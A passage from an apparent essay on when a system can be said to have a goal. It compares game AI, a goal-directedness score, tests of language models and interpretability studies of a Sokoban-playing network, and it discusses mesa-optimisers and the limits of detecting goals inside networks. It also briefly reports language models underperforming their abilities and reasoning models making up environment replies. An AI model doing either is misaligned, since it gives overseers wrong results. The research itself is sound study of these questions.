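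The known-goal score is also very sensitive to mistakes. If both experiments used the same settings, making one move in ten random cut the score from 37.8 to 2.4. A likely reason is that the least-committed policies make fewer mistakes where mistakes do more harm, while the random moves were as frequent beside the cliff as anywhere else. An agent whose errors are unrelated to the harm they do, such as a robot with a faulty motor, could score poorly for a goal even while pursuing it as well as it can.

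### Missing cheese, stones and second mice

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that behavioural measures can't establish objectively whether a system has a goal. Several of their cases are variations on the mouse and the cheese. If there is no cheese, no path is better than another for getting some, so a mouse that wants cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering at random. If a stone replaces the mouse, the stone's only possible action is both its best and its worst option. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

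The definition gives 0 in all three cases if the only result of interest is whether the system gets the cheese or falls into the hole. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score anything could get in the maze without cheese, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, but this is a problem only if the score is meant to measure whether the mouse has the goal. Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole would also score 0, as would *F.E.A.R.*'s rat for the goal of killing the player, and in each case the behaviour offers no evidence about the goal.

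The black hole example is harder to dismiss. If the observer records how long the mouse takes to fall in, a mouse that always takes the quicker of two directions gets a positive score. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the answer depends on how one sets up the formal model.

Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is more serious. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger? Would it still go if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow? The definition can compare two such goals only where they would lead to different actions. The random lamp distinguishes "reach the player" from "be at the lit door", and an open door that leads nowhere would distinguish it from "be at the open door". But one can always describe the goal more finely, so no finite series of tests will rule out every alternative. This is less of a problem for someone who can read Program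 B's code, because the program stores the result "guard reaches player" and compares its predictions with it.

Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the maze. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's, so the causal diagram contains a loop and the simple calculation no longer works. Methods from game theory can break the loop, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The difficulty is smaller when only one side adapts. *Pac-Man*'s ghosts follow fixed rules, so an observer could measure the player's goal-directedness by treating the ghosts as part of the maze.

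Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that a score describes the fit between a system and somebody's model of it, not the system alone. MacDermott and colleagues similarly treat the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. The observer chooses the variables and conditions, but after that, whether the guard scores 0.28 bits or 1 is a matter of fact. Dennett holds much the same view about the success of the intentional stance.

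### Allowing for ability

Two guards can both be right 80% of the time for different reasons. The first sees which entrance is open but errs at random in one round out of five, and scores 0.28 bits. The second sees only a lamp that is accurate 80% of the time, and always follows it. No guard with the same information could do better, so an observer who lists the lamp as its only input gives it the full bit. An observer who wrongly assumes that the second guard can see the entrances gives it 0.28 bits, and mistakes a lack of information for a weaker pursuit of the goal.

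Nobody can simply list what a language model is able to do, so Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure its abilities separately. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate

(*P* − *C*) / (*F* − *C*),

where *P* is the model's actual performance, *C* is what random choices would achieve, and *F* is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. For example, if random choices produce a tower 15 cm high, full use of the model's abilities would produce 17 cm, and the model builds one of 16.5 cm, it scores 1.5/2 = 0.75. The second guard scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1.

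The tasks involve three to five toy blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high:

- *Information gathering.* Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but the readings have a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height.
- *Cognitive effort.* Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible.
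- *Plan and execute.* Do the same, but build the towers step by step. Each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and there is a 20% chance that an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia appears.
- *Combined.* Build the two towers without being told the heights.

To find *F* for information gathering, the researchers asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors of this size to the true heights and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. The other tasks have their own subtasks, such as listing the possible arrangements, working out the height of a tower, and building an arrangement that someone else has chosen.

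Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. They left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. All eight took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then went ahead without them and built a poor tower as a result.

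High performance and high goal-directedness did not always go together. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored close to 1 for goal-directedness because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement but did no better than the others on the larger task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed worse when told that its answer didn't matter and better when told to "really go for it", but even with that encouragement it performed well below its estimated ability.

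A low score could also result from the length of the task, since long conversations can make language models less accurate. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the undivided task, so length did not fully explain the low scores. The models might also have been following other goals from their training, such as keeping answers short. The researchers accept this and say they measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions.

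A commentator in the forum post *GDM paper* puts the scores of Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4's above 70%, and concludes that the test is nearly saturated. If so, it can't show whether later models are more goal-directed than the best ones of early 2025. The commentator also points out that the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into subtasks.

### Wrong moves on the right map

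The ability-adjusted score still doesn't show whether a particular bad move came from a false belief or a different goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines this question using GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model received a maze as text and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. In open grids, all the moves in the comparison were optimal, but in the densest mazes only 66.6% were. Rotating or reflecting the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

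Keys did affect the model's behaviour. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards it. In another maze, two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% when there was no key. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games. An observer who knew only the instructed goal would count these moves as errors, but a second supposed goal, getting the key, predicts many of them.

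To check for false beliefs, the researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal in the reconstructed one. The model may therefore have been heading for the goal on an inaccurate map, like Program B with a false record of the doors. But since there are only four directions, some wrong moves would be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal in the reconstructed mazes, against about 87% in the real ones. Arghal and colleagues attribute this gap to having picked a single position for the agent and the goal when the reconstruction was blurred. When they allowed several candidate positions, more moves were optimal in the reconstructions than in the real mazes, though extra candidates also make it easier for a move to count as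 optimal by chance.

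## Trained networks: looking inside for goals that nobody wrote

Anyone with the source code of *F.E.A.R.* can find the data that hold a soldier's goal. A trained network is harder to inspect. It consists of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network's outputs score well. When the network runs, each input produces further numbers inside it, called activations. Nobody labels any of these numbers "goal" or "map", so researchers have to work out what they do. Arghal and colleagues, for example, had to train a second network to estimate where their language model placed the walls of a maze.

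A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a particular piece of information from a network's activations. In an intervention, researchers change the activations while the network runs and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

Both methods can mislead, even with the two guards. Suppose Program A keeps one number in memory, 0 if the left door is lit and 1 if the right door is. As long as the lamp was accurate, a probe trained to read from this number which door is *open* would always be right, even though the program has no information about which door is open. Changing the 0 to a 1 would send the guard to the other door, which would seem to confirm the probe's reading. A researcher would discover the mistake only if the lamp lit doors at random, because the probe would then be right half the time.

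Program B's stored goal is hard to find for a different reason. The goal is "guard reaches player" in every round, and a probe can only learn to tell apart cases that differ, so no probe trained on these rounds could find it.

### A network that learned to push boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a worker in a walled grid has to push boxes onto marked targets. The worker can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The levels used in the research below have four boxes and four targets in an area of 8 by 8 squares.

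In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network that plays Sokoban well. The most studied version has three layers, each keeping 32 numbers in memory for every square of the board. Before each move, the network updates its memory three times, in rounds called ticks. Its designers gave it no planner and no description of what each move does. It learns by trial and error. It gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and it loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a fraction of a point for every step. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained such a network for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of levels that were not in its training set.

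Bush and colleagues guessed that a network that plans would keep track of two things for each square. The first is whether the worker will step onto it again, and from which direction. The second is whether the worker will push a box off it again, and in which direction. For each, they trained a probe with five possible outputs: up, down, left, right and never. The probe received only one layer's 32 numbers for that square.

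Most squares never see another box, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which for each answer combines the share of the probe's answers that are right (*P*) with the share of true cases it finds (*R*):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Averaged over the five answers, the middle layer's probe scored 0.93 for box pushes and 0.86 for the worker's steps. Probes given the square on the board instead of the network's memory scored only 0.25 and 0.23. Adding the eight neighbouring squares raised the box-push score from 0.25 to 0.52 for the board probe, but only from 0.93 to 0.95 for the memory probe, so the network stores its plan for a square mostly at that square.

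The decoded plan is like a map with arrows on it, whereas a GOAP plan is an ordered list of actions. Bush and colleagues checked whether the network also keeps such a list by training larger probes to predict its moves from one to ten steps ahead. These did only slightly better than probes that saw just the board, so the network probably doesn't store its plan as a list.

### Plans that change before the worker moves

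The arrows appear gradually. In levels that Bush and colleagues built by hand, chains of arrows grew forward from boxes and backward from targets until they met, often for several boxes at once. Some early plans could not have worked. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor, which would have cut the worker off from another box. A few ticks later, they led it along a longer route. In other levels, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, then led one of them to a different target.

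When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows shifted to a route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed less reliably, and in two of the five examples shown, the network kept to the longer route. The examples were selected, so they show what the network can do but not how often it does it.

Bush and colleagues also gave the network more time by making it wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels. Over these 15 extra ticks, its plan came to predict its later actions more accurately. They then built levels in which a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the nearer box straight onto its target earns a point but blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of these levels, the network needed no waiting steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one when it was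 6, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. This pattern fits a plan that grows back from the far end by about four squares per step. There is no obvious reason why a list of stored reactions would need more time for a longer corridor.

The network sometimes gains this extra time through its own moves. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that six waiting steps raised the success rate of their own copy by 4.7%. They also found that the worker sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, mostly at the start of a level, even though every step lowers the score. The decoded plan was worse than usual when a circle began (an F1 score of 0.51, against 0.68 at comparable moments) and improved about 60% faster than usual during the circle. Forcing the network to wait six steps removed about three quarters of the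 early circles.

In most cases, the network needed the extra time it gained by walking in a circle, but not the walking itself. When the researchers replaced a circle with an equal number of waiting steps, the worker afterwards took the same path for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that hard levels simply cause both bad plans and aimless walking.

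### Rewriting the plan

A probe that predicts behaviour may have found something that the network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues tried changing the plan. In their test levels, the worker could walk or push a box along either a short route or a long one, and the network normally chose the short one. The researchers changed the network's memory of squares on both routes. To the squares on the short route, they added the numbers that the probe associates with "never". To the first square of the long route, they added the numbers it associates with the appropriate direction. They counted a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made random changes of similar size.

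| Layer changed | Worker's route: probe's numbers | Worker's route: random | Box's route: probe's numbers | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The figures for the third layer are the most convincing, because the random changes succeeded surprisingly often and their results varied widely. The network could not solve similar levels with a blocked corridor without waiting, but adding a suitable arrow near the entrance let it solve some of them immediately.

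Hard levels are a tougher test because a box may have only one safe route. On these, Taufeeque and colleagues redirected a box in 49.3% of attempts. The success rate was 82.5% when they instead counted whether the box could be sent in any of the three other directions without getting stuck in an obvious way. The probe for the worker's steps had a respectable F1 score of 0.72, but changing the memory to match it altered the worker's move only 7.1% of the time. Much of what that probe read therefore had little influence on the worker. When the researchers stopped interfering with a bad plan, the network usually found a better one and followed it, much as a *F.E.A.R.* soldier replans.

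Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later found a way to read the plan without probes. The three layers store 96 numbers for each square, and each number belongs to a "channel" that has the same role on every square. They inspected the channels one by one and found 59 that mark routes. For instance, a high value in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When they erased what these 59 channels carried from one step to the next, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to a random 37 of the route channels.

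Directly changing the box channels altered the worker's next move in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% using the earlier probe. Changing the channels that mark the worker's own path altered it in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% using the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had relied partly on channels that merely correlate with the plan, much as a probe of Program A would rely on the lamp.

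### How the network finds a route

The same analysis found that the arrows spread through kernels, which are small blocks of weights that determine how the value on one square affects the values on nearby squares. Some kernels extend a chain of "right" arrows one square to the right, others extend it to the left, back from a target, and others add turns. These weights contain the information that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right, so they form part of an outcome model that nobody wrote.

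Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and its target is on square 6, so that squares 1 to 5 each need a "right" arrow. If the chain of arrows grows from both ends by one square per tick, squares 1 and 5 get their arrows first, then 2 and 4, then 3, and the route is complete in three ticks. Growing only from the box would take five. At a wall, the network produces negative values. The same kernels pass these values back along the chain, erasing the end of the route so that another can replace it.

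If two routes lead to the target, the network can represent both for a while. Channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, so the slightly stronger one soon wins. When the researchers removed the connections behind this suppression, both routes stayed active. A shorter route usually wins because its two ends meet sooner. GOAP compares the total costs of its plans, but the Sokoban network doesn't appear to store route length at all, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

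Researchers have disagreed about whether this amounts to search. Bush and colleagues thought it closely resembled a search from both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the sense of generating several plans and picking the one with the highest predicted value. They found no sign that it held two plans at once or assigned a value to either. The 2025 analysis found competing routes that the probes had missed, and likens the strength of a route to an estimate of its value. But that strength depends partly on timing and on built-in biases towards certain directions, so the network selects by outcome only in a loose sense.

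In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues went further and called the network a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The evidence for internal planning is strong, and they also found the same kinds of kernel in four other networks trained separately on the same task. The evidence for a stored goal is weaker. Some channels mark where the targets are, and when a level puts them elsewhere, the network plans routes there, much as a ghost turns towards a new tile. But the instruction to push boxes *onto* targets, rather than away from them or against the walls, is part of the weights that start chains of arrows at boxes and targets, not a separate item that somebody could replace.

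The 2024 study came close to testing for a stored goal when it used a probe to predict which target the network would fill next. Changing the network's memory to match another target affected the worker's behaviour in only 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% under the more generous count. The network may have no separate record of its next target, or the probe, which had an F1 score of 0.54, may not have found it. The overall goal is even harder to probe for because, like Program B's, it never changes. In every level the goal is to put boxes on targets, while the routes differ, which helps to explain why researchers have found plans and not goals.

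### A language model's map of a maze

In the Sokoban network, each square of the board has its own place in memory. A language model has no such layout, so its plans should be harder to find. Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B in mazes from 7 to 15 squares wide, with six wall densities. They recorded its activations just before it began to reason in writing about its next move and just after it finished.

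The probe received the activations and a square's coordinates, and predicted what was there. In mazes 11 squares wide, a linear probe was right 39.1% of the time, and one with an extra layer was right 75.7% of the time. The better probe rarely missed the model's position or the goal, though it tended to mark several neighbouring squares as well. Even in the largest mazes, its best guess was on average less than two squares from the correct one, but it was much worse at finding walls.

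The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves at once, so that it could not use one prediction to guess the next. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time from the activations before reasoning and 66.5% from those after. It predicted the first five moves together better from the activations before reasoning, getting all five right 7.3% of the time. That is far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, but it is much weaker evidence of a plan than in the Sokoban network, where a probe could predict box pushes 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The map also became harder to decode after reasoning, with accuracy falling from about 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the layout of the maze towards the next move.

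In mazes with few walls, 88.4% of the model's wrong moves were right on the decoded map, and so might reflect false beliefs. In the densest mazes, only 37.4% were. Coincidence probably explains some of this difference, since in an open space two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. Conversely, in the smallest mazes, 86.6% of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were right in the real maze. The model received the full text of the maze at every step, and it evidently had better information than the probe could recover. A wrong move that fits the decoded map is therefore only weak evidence of what the model believed.

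Interventions did not show whether the model uses the map the probe found to choose its moves. The researchers moved the goal or the model's position, recorded the resulting activations, and copied them into a run with the original maze. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once did change it, but only with the activations for the text of the maze or those just before the answer. In 144 control runs, where the move should have stayed the same, it did. But replacing every layer's activations for the text of a maze is much like showing the model another maze. The experiment confirms that the model's moves depend on where it and the goal are, which its behaviour already suggested, but not that they depend on the map.

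### Can one read a goal from the weights?

A probe can't find a goal that never varies, so researchers can instead train many networks on different goals and compare them. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera made an early attempt at a general detector in 2024. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, they trained classifiers to tell from a network's activations whether its training had used a sparse or a dense scoring function, and took sparsity as a sign of goal-directedness. A sparse function gives a score in only a few situations, such as on reaching an exit. The label is the weak point because it describes the network's training rather than what the network learned. A robot trained with a dense function, which scores every step in the right direction, could also learn to head for the exit.

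Rajcic and Søgaard tried to identify a network's task from its weights alone. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks were to separate two clusters of points, but the clusters had different positions and spreads. The researchers then used linear and non-linear probes to predict from the weights which task each network had learned. Once there were enough networks for a reliable result, both kinds of probe did no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because one goal can be realised in so many ways that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

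A tiny example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network multiplies its input *x* by *a*₁ in one hidden unit and by *a*₂ in another, multiplies the results by *b*₁ and *b*₂, and adds them up. Its output is

(*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂)*x*.

The weights (*a*₁, *a*₂, *b*₁, *b*₂) = (2, −1, 3, 1) give 5*x*, and so do (−2, 1, −3, −1), with every sign reversed. A linear probe multiplies each weight by a fixed number and adds the results, so if one network gets a total of 4, the other gets −4, although both do the same thing. A non-linear probe could learn to multiply the right pairs of weights, but it might need a great many examples.

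This explanation works only for networks with hidden units. Without them, the weights directly determine the line between the clusters, so a probe should beat guessing whenever the two tasks need clearly different lines. Rajcic and Søgaard call their networks linear and feed-forward, but their account of the experiment doesn't give the number of layers, so it's hard to know how surprising the probe's failure is. Separating points is also a very weak example of a goal, because these networks take no actions and so bring about no result.

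The failure bears little on the Sokoban probes. Bush and colleagues probed one trained network at a time and compared its activations across many boards. A channel that represents "box right" on one board represents the same on the next, so it doesn't matter that another network might use a different channel. The failure bears even less on interventions, which test what a state does instead of trying to recognise it by its appearance. Taufeeque and colleagues even found meaningful structure in the weights, though they first had to learn from the activations which channels represented which directions.

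The argument does count against a universal goal detector. All five networks in the 2025 analysis had the same design, with a place in memory for every square, and a probe made for them would be useless on GPT-OSS-20B. A detector trained on networks whose goals researchers know could easily miss the same goal in a network that works differently, so a failure to detect a goal would be poor evidence that the network had none.

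Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that a system must represent its goal. They cite a 2024 study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues of brain cells in mice that track how far the animal has progressed through a task. On Rajcic and Søgaard's reading, the mice don't need to represent a goal explicitly to reach it. Arghal and colleagues could similarly estimate from the model's activations how many steps remained to the goal, with an average error of about three steps. But progress is always measured towards something, so if moving the reward changes which places count as close to the goal, the record of progress carries information about the goal, even if no single cell represents it.

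Their last objection is that a goal may lie partly outside the system. An astronaut on the way to the Evening Star is on the way to Venus, whether or not the astronaut knows this. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. An experimenter could tell these two goals apart with a yellow sponge, because a mouse that only looks for yellow should go to it. No similar test could separate the Evening Star from Venus, because they are the same planet, and there may be nothing inside the astronaut's head that determines which planet the name refers to.

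The same applies to the Sokoban network. A high value in one of its target channels stands for a target only because the weights connect it to a certain mark on the board and pushing a box onto that mark earned points during training. Someone who had only the network's activations, without the boards that produced them, might find chains of arrows from one square to another but could not tell that they were routes for boxes.

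## Which structural features justify ascribing a goal

Training gave the Sokoban network some of the features that Monolith's engineers wrote into *F.E.A.R.*'s soldiers, though they are often less clear-cut in the network. The table compares the network with the hand-written designs. HTN planners have two rows because the planner for Nau's traveller predicts the effects of every step, while *Killzone*'s predicts almost nothing.

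| System | Stored goal | Goals separate from actions | Outcome model | Selects by outcome | Actions ahead | Replans | Learns what actions do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pac-Man* ghost | Yes, unless frightened | Partly | Minimal | Yes | 1 | No | No |
| *Halo 2* tree | No | No | No | No | 0 | No | No |
| *F.E.A.R.* soldier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Several | Yes | No |
| Nau's traveller | Destination only | Partly | Yes | No | Several | Not in the example | No |
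| *Killzone* character | No | No | Almost none | No | Several | In a sense | No |
| Sim | As response curves | Yes | Needs only | Yes | 1 | No | No |
| Sokoban network | Target squares only | Partly | Partly | Loosely | Dozens | Yes | In training only |

Some cells in the table depend on how the feature is interpreted. Guerrilla's planner looks ahead only in the sense that it puts future actions in sequence. It constantly remakes its plans, but it is unclear whether this counts as replanning, because the task "behave" doesn't specify a result that a new plan could reach in a different way.

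The last table entry for the network is also debatable. The network learned from experience where a pushed box goes, but its weights stay fixed after training, so it would probably need more training if boxes began to slide two squares at a time.

The *Halo 2* row covers only the tree. The code that picks a firing point would get a "yes" for selecting by outcome, so the verdict on a character can depend on which part of its program we examine.

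The systems can't be ranked on a single scale. The network looks much further ahead than the soldier, but a programmer can give the soldier a new goal with one edit. The ghost stores a goal but looks ahead very little, while the traveller's planner looks well ahead but stores only a fragment of a goal. To say which of these systems have goals, we have to decide which columns matter.

### Searching for the best option

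*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Because this definition depends on how a system works internally, two guards could behave alike and only one be an optimiser. The definition matters for trained networks because a network might turn out to be an optimiser, and its developers would then need to know its objective.

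The soldier qualifies easily, since the paper counts planning algorithms as optimisers. A Sim's program scores every available action, and a ghost's compares up to three exits, so both qualify on a small scale. The traveller's planner does not qualify, because it accepts the first recipe that works and doesn't score any. Taufeeque and colleagues call the Sokoban network a mesa-optimiser, but the instruction to push boxes onto targets is spread through its weights, and it is unclear whether that is explicit enough to qualify. Philosophers offer little help here because, as Ward (2026) notes in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, they have mostly studied states that describe the world. Ward asks what makes a state that shapes a system's actions a representation at all.

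The definition is too narrow for ascribing goals. The horse breeder's program does not qualify as an optimiser because it works out its plan without trying alternatives, even though a search would have produced the same plan.

The definition is also too broad. Read literally, it counts a guard as an optimiser if the guard's program scores the lit door 1 and the dark door 0, then picks the higher-scoring output by an explicit rule. But this program is only Program A with scores added.

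The scoring guard makes no predictions. In *Agency as a functional kind*, Davoody Beni (2026) treats prediction as the essential property of agency, defined as the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's own actions. The proposal is deliberately inclusive and covers both living and artificial agents. It excludes the scoring guard and the *Halo 2* tree but includes the soldier, whose planner works through possible future states of the world.

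Nau's traveller is a problem for this view if the view is meant to identify which systems have goals. The planner models the outcome of every step but never compares the final outcome with a desired result. The same would be true of a navigation device that showed where each turn led but never recommended one.

The two proposals work better together. Suppose a system has a goal if it predicts the results of its options and picks one because the predicted result fits a stored objective. The scoring guard fails this test because it predicts nothing, and the traveller fails because its planner has no objective to compare its predictions with. The soldier, the horse breeder and the Sim pass, and the ghost barely passes.

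### Learning what leads to what

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that having a goal requires a certain history of learning or selection, and that reinforcement learning provides one. In reinforcement learning, a system's output affects what it encounters next, and training rewards good performance over a whole series of outputs. Such a system can come to produce an output because of what that output makes possible later, which Butlin calls instrumental behaviour.

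A common method, Q-learning, shows how this happens. The system keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow from action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the reward just received, *γ* makes later rewards count for less, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation.

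Suppose a learning soldier with an empty gun gets 3 points for a punch, 0 for reloading and 10 for a shot. Let *γ* be 0.9, let all estimates start at 0, and let each adjustment cover the full difference. The first time the soldier reloads and shoots, the estimate for reloading stays at 0 and the estimate for shooting rises to 10. The second time, the adjustment for reloading is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate for reloading is now higher than the 3 for punching, so the soldier reloads.

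Butlin contrasts this with AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. Its developers trained it by supplying the correct label for each image. Labelling one picture "panda" has no effect on which picture comes next, so AlexNet cannot label a picture in order to bring something about.

The learning soldier prefers reloading but has no record that reloading fills the gun. Once trained, it compares scores attached to actions, as the scoring guard does. Butlin's minimal agency therefore requires neither a stored goal nor an outcome model. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) reserves a more demanding kind of agency, which may reasonably be called action for reasons, for reinforcement learners that use a model of their environment to search ahead.

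The Sokoban network is a minimal agent on this view, and perhaps more than that, because its chains of arrows resemble a search ahead. The soldier in *F.E.A.R.* is not even a minimal agent because it never learned anything, even though its planner works out that it should reload in order to shoot. A set of learned habits would meet the learning requirement that this planner, with its written records, fails.

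Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* replaces the single line with five dimensions, and a system can score high or low on each. Dung mentions video game AI only briefly, saying that it acts without waiting for a prompt but affects only a virtual world. The other verdicts below follow from applying Dung's criteria.

| Dimension | *F.E.A.R.* soldier | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Fairly high, since it represents results separately from the actions that lead to them | At least minimal |
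| Autonomy | Minimal, since it acts unprompted but relies on built-in knowledge | Higher, since it learned how to play |
| Efficacy | Low, since its world is virtual | Low, for the same reason |
| Planning | None that counts | Yes |
| Intentionality | None | None |

The planning row looks odd, since the soldier can make a four-step plan to fetch a pipe. Dung follows Butlin in counting planning only if the system learned how means lead to ends, arguing that planning contributes to agency only when it is somewhat flexible. But learning is only one source of flexibility. The soldier can immediately use the same records for a new goal, which a network trained on one goal may be unable to do. The network does better when nobody knows in advance what the actions do.

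Dung also disagrees with Butlin about what it takes to act for reasons. A system that uses a model to pick the action with the best predicted result has what psychologists call goal-directed control. Dung counts this under goal-directedness but thinks acting for reasons takes more. For Dung, it is enough to have beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons and revise them, but no character in these games has that ability.

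Graded accounts avoid forcing a yes or no, but they can leave unanswered what justifies ascribing a goal. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out that "agent" still has no standard definition, and sort existing tests of AI systems under five headings. One is goal-directed behaviour, so readers have to look elsewhere for what a goal requires.

Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, adds a requirement that none of the seven columns covers. A system with several goals needs some way to stop its pursuit of one from undermining the others. Shea observes that behavioural accounts such as Dennett's already include this requirement, because behaviour that constantly defeats itself wouldn't fit any set of goals well. A realist has to add it, since a program could store several goals and still work against itself.

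The games contain mechanisms that keep behaviours from interfering with one another. A bonus stops a Sim from going back and forth between the fridge and the television, and a soldier's goals have an order of priority. The Sokoban network seems to have developed its own mechanism, since its early plans sometimes sent two boxes to the same target and its later ones did not. But coherence alone is not a sign of a goal, because the *Halo 2* tree's fixed order also prevents interference without any stored goal.

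### A table with every answer in it

All the structural accounts assume that it matters how a system produces its behaviour. Block defended this assumption with an imaginary machine that holds a typed conversation for an hour. A large team of programmers lists every hour-long conversation in which one side's contributions are sensible, and stores the list on tape. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the conversation so far and types the next line.

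Block's machine responds sensibly to anything by using memorised answers, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun. Block compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) calls the worry about memorised answers the best argument against judging intelligence by behaviour, though its author has written a paper arguing that no memorising machine could pass a behavioural test.

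We can build a miniature of Block's machine for the entrance example. The program stores which goal the guard has and whether the paths are straight or crossed, and looks up the guard's move in a table. As before, the alarm switch is outside the closed entrance.

| Goal | Paths | Left door open | Right door open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player | Straight | Left path | Right path |
| Player | Crossed | Right path | Left path |
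| Alarm switch | Straight | Right path | Left path |
| Alarm switch | Crossed | Left path | Right path |

These eight entries match Program B in every test described so far, including the change of goal and the corrected record of the paths. The table program has a stored goal, because changing one item redirects the guard, but it never predicts where a path leads. A tester could reveal this difference by adding a third destination, since Program B would need only the new location, while the table would need four more entries. Block can reply that whoever wrote the table might have included those entries from the start.

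The obvious objection is that tables soon become too big. Block cites an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation of 100 such sentences could then go in (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the claim he is attacking is about what the word "intelligence" means. Requiring a machine to avoid such rapid growth would set a condition on its internal processing, which would concede Block's point.

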